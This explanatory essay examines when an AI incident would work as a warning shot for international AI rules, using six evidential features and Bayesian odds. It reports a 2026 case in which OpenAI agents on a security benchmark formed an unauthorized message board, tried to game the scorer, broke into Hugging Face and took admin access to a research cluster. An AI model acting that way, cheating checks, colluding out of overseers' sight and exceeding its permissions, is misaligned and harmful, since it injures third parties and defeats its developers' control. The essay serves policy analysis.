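# What would make an AI incident hard to explain away

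## The dispute over international AI rules and the six features

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence needs binding international rules. Such rules would be set by treaty. They would limit how companies may build, test and release the most capable AI systems, apply equally in every country that signs, and give each country some way to check that the others comply. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, finds that most existing efforts go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint.

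In the United Nations General Assembly debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 statements raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On September 23, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Part of the background was a series of accidents. The best known was the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had just called for binding safety measures. The United States and China, the leading countries in AI, did not join them.

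### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of international rules think the absence of binding global limits on advanced AI is the greater danger, because they fear an unregulated race. A company that slows down to make its systems safer may lose ground to one that doesn't, and a government that restrains its own companies runs the same risk against a foreign rival. Supporters therefore want a rule that restrains everyone at once.

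Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, is among the best-known supporters of international AI rules. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he argued that AI agents from leading companies had recently acted against their instructions, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. He said the companies admit that their products carry catastrophic risks and have no convincing technical solution, but continue because they see themselves as locked in a race. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he calls for institutions and treaties, with guardrails similar to the controls on nuclear arms.

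Supporters don't all want the same rules. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council for an agreement that AI must not build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common testing standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for safeguards. Both men would go on building AI under such rules. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further and calls for a halt to frontier AI development.

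Opponents of international AI rules object for largely unrelated reasons. Some think such limits are unnecessary, some think they are unworkable, and others think they are more dangerous than having no limits.

Some fear that international AI rules would concentrate global power. A body strong enough to stop any country from training a powerful model would itself hold great power, and it is unclear who could correct it. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the argument more fully in a speech in New Delhi in February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) warned that preoccupation with risk becomes an excuse for centralization, and so raises the danger of "tyrannical control". The argument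 is awkward for supporters of international rules because they partly agree with it. Amodei and Altman also told the Security Council that no single company or country should hold the power of AI. The two sides disagree about whether power is more likely to concentrate in a global body or in a single company or country.

Others put national advantage first, and the same speech is also a main source for their view. In it, Kratsios described an American strategy for winning the AI race, urged other countries to adopt American technology, and said "We totally reject global governance of AI." Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that the US government would press other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Wilkinson and colleagues explain this position by arguing that a treaty offers the United States little, because it hosts many of the largest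 AI companies and can regulate them at home whenever it likes.

China's position is harder to classify. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council about powers seeking "digital hegemony", and the Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese positions at that meeting as opposites. But Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept inspections that open its companies' model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outsiders. Without some form of inspection, countries would have to trust each other to follow binding limits.

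Another group regards AI as an ordinary technology, powerful in the way electricity was, which will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They favour resilience, meaning measures that limit damage whatever its source, over restrictions on who may build AI. Kratsios recommends a similar approach in practice, with each country updating its existing laws sector by sector. But he does not share the2 premise that AI is an ordinary technology, since he also calls it a revolution in human history.

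Finally, some people see talk of rogue AI as company hype. On this view, a firm that warns of its product's terrible power is advertising it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, though they are critics of the industry and want more regulation of the harms AI does now. Others who dismiss the danger are friendlier to the industry. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown, and Trump called the existential threat a "hoax", as Roytburg reported. Trump still expects the technology to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

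One person can hold several of these reasons at once, as Trump and Kratsios do. An incident that refutes one of them may not change that person's conclusion.

According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the US administration opposed any framework from an international body, but Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues. The United States and China also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in September. So even governments that reject global rules accept that a bad enough event can concern all countries.

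### Incidents, warning shots and explaining away

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm that its developers or users did not intend or that the law forbids. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to rob pensioners, that is an AI incident because it is illegal, even though the fraudster intends the harm. A military drone strike that lawfully hits the target its operators chose is not an AI incident.

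A *warning shot* is an incident short of catastrophe that leads people to take a larger future danger seriously. Whether an incident qualifies therefore depends partly on how people respond to it. The same break-in could lead one government to take the danger seriously while another treats it as a technical fault.

Writers use the term "warning shot" loosely. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collected several competing definitions, including one in which a warning shot must itself be a global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones. On the same list, a "warning sign" is any event that increases concern, harmful or not. A "fire alarm" creates common knowledge that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable. This last idea is useful because a minister may privately find an incident alarming and still do nothing until it is clear that other ministers are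 alarmed too.

*Catastrophe* here means harm so large that it cannot serve as a warning, because people would no longer be in a position to act on it. Examples are mass death worldwide and permanent loss of human control over AI. The line between a very bad incident and a catastrophe is blurry.

To *explain away* an incident is to attribute it to a cause that leaves one's view of AI risk unchanged. That cause may well be the true one. If an incident happened because an engineer carelessly left a door open, the engineer's carelessness is a good explanation, and nobody need fear AI more because of it. Supporters can explain things away too. When safeguards stop an AI system before it does damage, a supporter may attribute the outcome to luck and learn nothing about the safeguards.

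### Why people expect an incident to settle it

Many people in this debate expect a sufficiently bad incident to end it. Supporters of international rules are asking governments to give up growth and military advantage now to prevent something that has never happened, and governments are generally bad at that. After an incident the request is easier to grant, because officials would be responding to a failure that everyone has seen. Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress on global rules may only become possible once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, and that a crisis helps by shortening the time for decisions and weakening the players who can block them. They cite the Chernobyl disaster, among other cases, as a precedent. The essay *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* puts the expectation in everyday terms: "We'll have some sort of warning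 shot and politicians will wake up." It then casts doubt on this, arguing that political groups now get their picture of the world from different feeds.

The record so far supports some of that doubt. *If Anyone Builds It* recalls that around 2010 people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". The page attributes this to the behaviour first appearing in its least worrying form, in a small fraction of attempts, in contrived laboratory scenarios, and perhaps as role-play, all of which gave people reasons to wait.

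That passage dates from August 2025, and "shrug" is no longer the right word. The incidents of 2026 helped to bring AI before the Security Council, but they did not change the American government's position. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in February, five months before the Hugging Face breach. In September, two months after the breach, he told the Council that the United States wholly rejected any attempt to build a globalist system for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), as Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reported. The breach changed what governments were talking about, but it seems to have had much less effect on what the American government believed.

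### The six features

Part of the trouble is that most incidents can be explained away with obvious excuses. The table lists six features that would prevent this and the excuse each one would rule out.

| Feature | What it requires | Excuse it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear attribution to AI | An AI system's own actions produced the harm, and it is known whose system it was | "It was not AI" |
| Large counterfactual contribution | Without the AI, the harm would have been much less likely or much smaller | "It would have happened anyway" |
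| Severity | The harm is too large for people outside the field to wave off | "The harm was minor" |
| Cross-border damage | People or institutions in more than one country suffer the harm | "It is one country's problem" |
| Spontaneous origin | The harmful behaviour arose without anyone designing a situation to produce it | "It was set up" |
| Independent verification | Investigators whom the developer does not control, and whom rival camps and states accept, confirm the account | "We only have the company's word" |

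An incident can easily have one feature without another. Investigators might prove that an AI agent stole a company's files (clear attribution) and also find that a human thief was about to take them using the same stolen password (small counterfactual contribution). Outside experts might confirm every detail of a dangerous act that researchers had set out to provoke. All six features are matters of degree, so saying that an incident "has" one means it has enough of it to make the corresponding excuse sound strained.

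Different opponents will tend to make different excuses. Someone who regards AI as ordinary technology will point out that people were breaking into computers long before AI agents existed, which disputes the AI's counterfactual contribution. Someone who suspects hype has particular reason to distrust a company's own report, since on that view even a confession is good publicity, so independent verification probably matters most to them. A government that puts national advantage first can accept that the harm was real and serious and still call it a matter for domestic law, unless the damage crossed a border.

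Supporters of international AI rules have to meet the same tests. If they blame a power cut on a rogue AI, they must provide evidence that the AI caused it. They should also expect questions about who designed any laboratory demonstration they rely on.

In 2026 a group advocating a halt to frontier AI proposed a similar list for a slightly different purpose. It gives eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. The event must be likely to happen, come early enough, make a visceral impression, happen suddenly and surprise its audience. People must attribute it to AI, it must turn them against further AI development, and a workable policy must be ready. Only attribution appears on both lists by name, although severity overlaps with the visceral impression. Attribution also differs between the lists, because under the eight criteria people need only *perceive* AI as the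 cause, whether or not it was. That may be enough to start a political movement, but an opponent who later learns that AI was not responsible will have a good excuse to dismiss the incident.

An earlier survey of historical disasters identified five conditions under which a warning shot tends to produce an international agreement: existing institutions with technical expertise and diplomatic standing, clear attribution, harm across borders, aligned political incentives, and solutions that are ready to use. Clear attribution and cross-border harm are also among the six features. The other three conditions depend on the circumstances in which an incident occurs rather than on the incident itself.

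Neither list has a separate entry for spontaneous origin or independent verification, though the survey's emphasis on trusted technical institutions comes close to the latter. Counterfactual contribution appears only as part of attribution, in the requirement that AI be materially involved. These omissions make sense in lists of what moves governments to act, since a frightened public rarely asks for controlled comparisons. The three features are meant to address sceptics, who do ask for such evidence.

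## What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026 and how it was explained

The breach of Hugging Face began as a security test at OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its newest AI models could break into software so that it could choose suitable safeguards. It ran the models as agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them away from the internet and from each other. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

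Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them, and ExploitGym's designers estimate that nobody can exploit 30 to 40% of the programs in the intended way. The agents still rarely gave up. OpenAI had given some of them enough computing budget to run for days. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents.

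### Earlier signs, May to early July

The first signs came two months before the breach. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note in one of OpenAI's internal software services, asking any other agent to upload a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some of this internet access.

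On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents used the software service so heavily that it went offline. OpenAI investigated, found that someone or something had gained administrator access to the service, and rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the message board. Testing resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

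### The intrusion

Agents set up a new message board on July 8. An agent stuck on an unsolvable task posted the first message, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and the reasoning that the models write as they work. They estimate that the internal research model powered about 95% of the agents involved in the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers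 to the public, powered the rest.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag and fail any that had cheated. This idea came from a research paper about ExploitGym. Dozens and then hundreds of agents therefore joined projects to fool or tamper with the scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others.

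Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. The platform hosted data from related tests, and the agents were looking mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Stealing answers was a lesser aim, since many agents already had their flags. The attack rested on a false assumption, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had already calculated.

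On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning agents began extracting data from a Hugging Face server. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's machines, and hundreds of agents had dropped other projects to take part. About 700 joined the attack in all. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part.

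The agents expressed some reservations in their written reasoning. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal of finding a solution. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized the activity as out of scope and unethical, but joined because it might help the group's wider effort to cheat.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down before they could finish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

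### Disclosure and the two reports

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the entire intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know which model powered the agents, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

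OpenAI did not yet know either that its own agents were behind the break-in. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network, and by July 19 they had administrator access to a research cluster there. Their activity set off an alert, and on July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

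On July 21 OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were behind the breach, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". It said the models had been "hyperfocused" on the test and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services during the incident. It said two of those accounts had played no part in compromising Hugging Face.

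The two main reports, one from OpenAI and one from Wijk and colleagues, appeared on August 26. They agree on the main course of events but differ somewhat on the agents' motives. OpenAI still describes the search for solutions online as a primary motive, but also says that mistaken assumptions about the scorer kept many of the agents going. It names four behaviours that contributed to the breach: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting at tasks that looked impossible, communicating without authorization, and adopting one another's goals.

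The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* notes that researchers at Parse published another reconstruction on September 25. It described attempts to reach Hugging Face's private Slack messages, though some of the attempted actions were not confirmed to have succeeded. OpenAI said the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

### The damage

A security team would call this a serious breach. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and cloud accounts. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never reached the product.

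The consequences for Hugging Face's users seem to have been small. The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. When it disclosed the breach, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer data. OpenAI's technical report later described access to some private data on the platform, including files from CyberGym, a security test related to ExploitGym. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or the availability of its products.

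The agents also took over an application that a customer was hosting with Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said the agents had not compromised its platform. Nobody reported any injuries. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the immediate consequences as limited, but added that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

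### Six explanations

Many of the explanations appeared within days of OpenAI's admission, when the public knew very little. On July 24, Booth listed some of what was still unknown, including how long the agents had been running, whether they had worked together and what instructions they had received. Several experts told Booth that these gaps made the breach's severity hard to judge. The August reports answered most of these questions, but articles disputing the meaning of the breach were still appearing in November.

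OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It took the breach as evidence that capable agents, without proper safeguards, can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself rather than METR, also called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. The agents had mostly tried to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra argued that future agents might cover their tracks much better if they tried to fool people.

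Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that the system had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. On this view, the system cheated to reach a goal that people had given it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, replied in the same article that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. He considered "rogue" a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the model had developed no malicious goals of its own.

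Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) falls somewhere between the two. It compares AI models to genies, which grant wishes in ways the wisher did not expect or want. It also calls the breach a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, so it draws on three of the explanations.

Many security specialists saw the episode as an ordinary security failure. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argued, from the victim's side, that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its moves and the defences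 against them were familiar.

The law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI had turned an apology into an advertisement by describing its own control failure as proof of how powerful its models were. She pointed out that OpenAI was approaching a stock market listing and had enrolled Hugging Face, the victim, in a programme offering access to its models for defence. But she accepted that the breach was real and did not think OpenAI had staged it.

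Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described social media users who dismissed the breach as a marketing stunt. The column called this ridiculous because OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for days and law enforcement had become involved.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, published in Tech Policy Press, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argued that the words "rogue" and "misaligned" hid corporate negligence. They argued that a model's outputs result from decisions people make, so investigators should start with those decisions. They counted 64 days of operational failures, from May 26, when the internal team noticed the first signs, to July 29, when OpenAI found and shut down a remaining copy from the same family of research models.

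In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson criticized an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that described the agents as a civilization whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves for the swarm. Olson argued that such words suggest motives and feelings that nobody has shown to exist, and that they draw attention away from OpenAI's mistakes. "The danger is real, but the failures were human," Olson wrote. Patel answered that some behaviour is hard to make sense of without the language of intention and collaboration.

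Each explanation can be matched to a feature that the breach lacked, or that someone said it lacked.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Feature in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Real loss of control and a warning shot | OpenAI, Cotra | Severity: the damage was limited, so the warning depends on what later agents might do |
| A system doing what it was asked | Woodward | Spontaneous origin: people set the goal and told the agents to attack software |
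| Ordinary security failure | Guido, Khlaaf, SANS Internet Storm Center | Counterfactual contribution: poor isolation let the agents out, and human intruders use the same moves |
| Self-serving hype | Klonick | Independent verification: the first detailed account of the cause came from a company that could profit from it |
| Corporate negligence hidden by the word "rogue" | Nguyen and colleagues | Attribution: the decisions that mattered were OpenAI's, not the model's |
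| Misleading human language for machines | Olson | Attribution: talk of wanting and conspiring treats software as the culprit |

None of the six explanations depends on whether the damage crossed a border. Most of the people who offered them were security specialists, researchers and commentators, who had little reason to raise the point.

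## When evidence should move people who start far apart

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, describes how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is easiest to state in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Someone who gives a claim a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99, and someone who gives it 50% has odds of 1 to 1. The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

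posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a person's odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are what they should be afterwards.

Suppose an opponent of the claim "advanced AI needs binding international rules" gives it a 1% chance of being true and a supporter gives it 50%. The table shows the probability each would reach after seeing evidence of different strengths.

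| Likelihood ratio | Opponent, starting at 1% | Supporter, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 20 | 17% | 95% |
| 50 | 34% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

A ratio of 1.1 leaves both people almost exactly where they were. A ratio of 50 moves the opponent a long way, but they still think the claim is probably false. The gap between the two people's probabilities grows from 49 percentage points to about 64. A pollster might call this polarization, even though both people moved in the same direction and multiplied their odds by the same number. The opponent's probability passes 90% only if the ratio is above 891.

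Neither person in this example is being unreasonable. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they have the same priors and all know each other's conclusions. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is a problem in practical disputes. Opponents and supporters of international rules clearly don't share priors. People may also fall short of the rule, since psychologists have found that they examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence.

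### Why innocent explanations weaken the evidence

An incident is weak evidence of a danger if it would have been nearly as probable without that danger. Take the claim that AI can cause grave harm outside human control, and suppose the news reports that an AI agent broke into a company and did great damage. With illustrative numbers again, say there is a 55% chance of seeing such a report within a few years if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the report could still appear because:

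- investigators mistook a human intruder for an AI
- human intruders would have done the same damage anyway
- the damage was much smaller than it first seemed
- someone designed a situation to make the AI misbehave
- the company invented or embellished the story

If each of these has a 10% chance and no two overlap, the report has a 50% chance of appearing when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is 55 divided by 50, or 1.1.

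Five of the six features each make one of these explanations improbable. For example, clear attribution rules out the human intruder, and independent verification rules out the embellished story. If investigators cut four of the five chances from 10% to 0.1% and the 55% stays the same, the ratio rises only to about 5, because the fifth explanation, still at 10%, can account for the report. Cutting that one to 0.1% as well raises the ratio to 110. So an incident can have most of the features and still be easy to explain away.

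People also disagree about these inputs. Someone who thinks AI companies will say anything for publicity will put the chance of an embellished story well above 10%, and so will get a lower ratio from the same report.

The breach of Hugging Face shows how one event can be weak evidence for one claim and stronger evidence for another. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that nobody should have been surprised that the models were *able* to carry out the attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, in attacks that would take human experts several working days. Anyone who knew this learned little from the breach about what AI can do.

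Whether the models would *choose* to attack a real company just to cheat on a test is a separate question, and Epoch AI called that choice a very important aspect of the incident. Even this had a small precedent in a model the UK institute had recently described, which tried to get into the system running the test after someone accidentally gave it an impossible task. The breach should therefore have moved people who hadn't followed such tests more than people who had.

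Other details of the breach favour the innocent explanations. Constantin reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-school and stoppable. Attacks like that would also occur if AI agents were merely a new source of familiar security problems.

### The limit set by distrust

Distrust limits how large the likelihood ratio can be. Let *r* be the chance that a false or distorted report of an incident would reach someone even if the claim were false. If the claim is true, the probability of the report is at most 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*r*.

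If *r* is 5%, the ratio cannot exceed 20, so the opponent in the example can move from 1% to 17% at most. For someone who doubts the whole account, extra detail from the same source, such as a higher death toll or a more frightening transcript, doesn't raise this limit unless it also makes a false report less likely. To move the opponent past 90%, *r* would have to be below about 0.11%, or roughly one in 900. Few opponents are likely to trust an AI company or a rival government that much.

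On July 23, shortly after OpenAI's admission, Willison (2026) linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in its title whether the breach was the first known runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". A reader who saw even a 5% chance that OpenAI would put out such a story if there were no real danger could not reasonably have given it a likelihood ratio above 20.

A second source can raise the limit if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two such reports each have a 5% chance of being false, the chance that both are false is 0.25%, so the limit rises from 20 to 400. That could raise the opponent's estimate to 80%. But if both reports rely on the same computer logs, errors in those logs would make both reports false, and the limit would stay much closer to 20.

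### Two premises

The conclusion that AI needs binding international rules depends on at least two premises. The *danger premise* is that AI can cause grave harm outside human control. The *containment premise* is that national measures cannot contain that harm. Someone who accepts the danger premise but rejects the containment premise will want better national laws instead of a treaty.

This makes the opponent harder to move than the first table suggests. Suppose the opponent arrived at 1% by giving each premise a 10% chance and treating them as independent. An incident with a ratio of 891 that bears only on the danger premise would raise that premise from 10% to 99%. The conclusion would rise only from 1% to 9.9%, because the containment premise would still be at 10%. If the same ratio applied to the whole conclusion, the opponent would reach 90%.

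Four of the six features concern the danger premise, because attribution, counterfactual contribution, severity and spontaneous origin help to show that an AI did something grave that nobody intended. Cross-border damage is the only feature that mainly concerns the containment premise, since it shows that an AI system can harm people whose own government has no power over it. Independent verification strengthens evidence for either premise.

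Even cross-border damage is incomplete evidence for containment, because the country where the company is based might have been able to prevent the harm with its own laws. The evidence would be stronger if the company had obeyed strict laws there and the harm had happened anyway.

Some evidence about the breach supports the danger premise while weakening the containment premise. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, discussed a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told top executives they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible. Marcus wanted OpenAI to replace its management and expected the warnings to be central evidence in any lawsuit, as in the scandal over the Ford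 Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank. This weakens the containment premise because national courts can deal with a negligent company without a treaty.

People who agreed that the breach was serious also drew opposite conclusions about policy. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) described how dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Days earlier, many of them had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download. AI safety advocates worried about these models because users can sometimes remove their safeguards, and because many observers thought they were only three to six months behind the models that attacked Hugging Face. If that estimate is right, it is probably better evidence for the containment premise than anything in the breach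 itself, because one country's laws can do little about a model that people all over the world have already downloaded.

### Is a warning shot an observation?

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that people will recognize a warning shot when they see one, arguing that it is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats, so people found them funny, made memes and set its words to music. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch.

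According to Gwern, people will keep explaining away warning shots because nothing bad happens in one. If it did, they would call it a disaster. An AI's failed attempt to do harm will tend to look incompetent, or even adorable. People who promise to worry once they see a warning shot are therefore promising to worry once something worries them, which commits them to nothing.

A near miss has a likelihood ratio close to 1 because both sides expected it. Gwern's example is the Cold War, when commanders came close to launching nuclear weapons several times. One person sees a series of lucky escapes, while another sees proof that the system worked, since no city was destroyed.

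The Hugging Face breach supports part of this argument. OpenAI called it a warning shot, while security specialists looking at much the same facts called it a containment failure. But the agents did real damage, so the breach doesn't fit Gwern's definition of a warning shot, although many people called it one.

People can also avoid the circularity by saying in advance what they would need to *observe*. A likelihood ratio applies to an observation, such as agents running commands on another company's servers without permission, not to the label "warning shot". Some AI safety advocates suggest asking politicians or military leaders beforehand which demonstration would convince them that something had to change.

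Even then, the wording has to be precise. An AI researcher once said they would change their mind if an AI took control of a data centre. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and people could argue at length about whether that counts.

### How many sceptics have to change their minds?

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasting AI development, proposed a demanding test for AI warning shots. An incident would count only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people, such as officials and AI researchers, who were sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI at the time. (Existential risks threaten human extinction or something comparably permanent.) Surveys before and after an incident could at least show whether it passed.

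Critics replied that almost no event would pass this test. One thought even COVID-19 would probably fail as a warning shot for worse pandemics. Another could think of only one event that might qualify for any existential risk, humanity having to divert an asteroid from Earth, and doubted that even this would convince half the sceptics.

Kokotajlo accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that an event that persuaded 10% of sceptics would be more realistic, and that it was unfair to consider only single events, because a series of smaller ones could gradually persuade most people. But he thought sceptics could dismiss a minor failure as an isolated case, far from an attempt to take over the world.

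Under the odds rule, ten incidents with a ratio of only 2 each have a combined ratio of 1,024, enough to move the opponent from 1% to 91%. This holds only if the innocent explanations are independent of each other. If "AI companies are careless about security" explains the first incident, it may explain the next nine just as well, and the combined ratio would then be far lower.

### What forecasters said would move them

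The most detailed evidence on what would change people's minds comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. They recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The study is now dated, because the participants were thinking about much weaker AI systems.

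The 11 sceptics were two subject experts and nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were experts, whom the researchers found through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism movement.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and holding video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants gave reasons for their changes that were unrelated to the debate. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

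Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants how their estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. The table gives the median answers for some of these events. Participants spent about an hour on some questions and no more than ten minutes on others.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of the event | Sceptics' estimate of catastrophe if it happens | Concerned group's estimate if it happens |
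|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or over $10 billion of damage within three days (ten minutes) | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger (ten minutes) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 37% |
| The same two disasters (one hour) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one hour) | 1% | 1% | 25% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power, for example by hacking (ten minutes) | 5% | 0.2% | 30% |

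The sceptics' answers imply likelihood ratios between about 2 and 13, but someone who starts at 0.1% needs a ratio of nearly 9,000 to pass 90%. The last event in the table is quite close to what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked another company and OpenAI shut down the models. In 2023, the median sceptic expected such an event to change their estimate very little.

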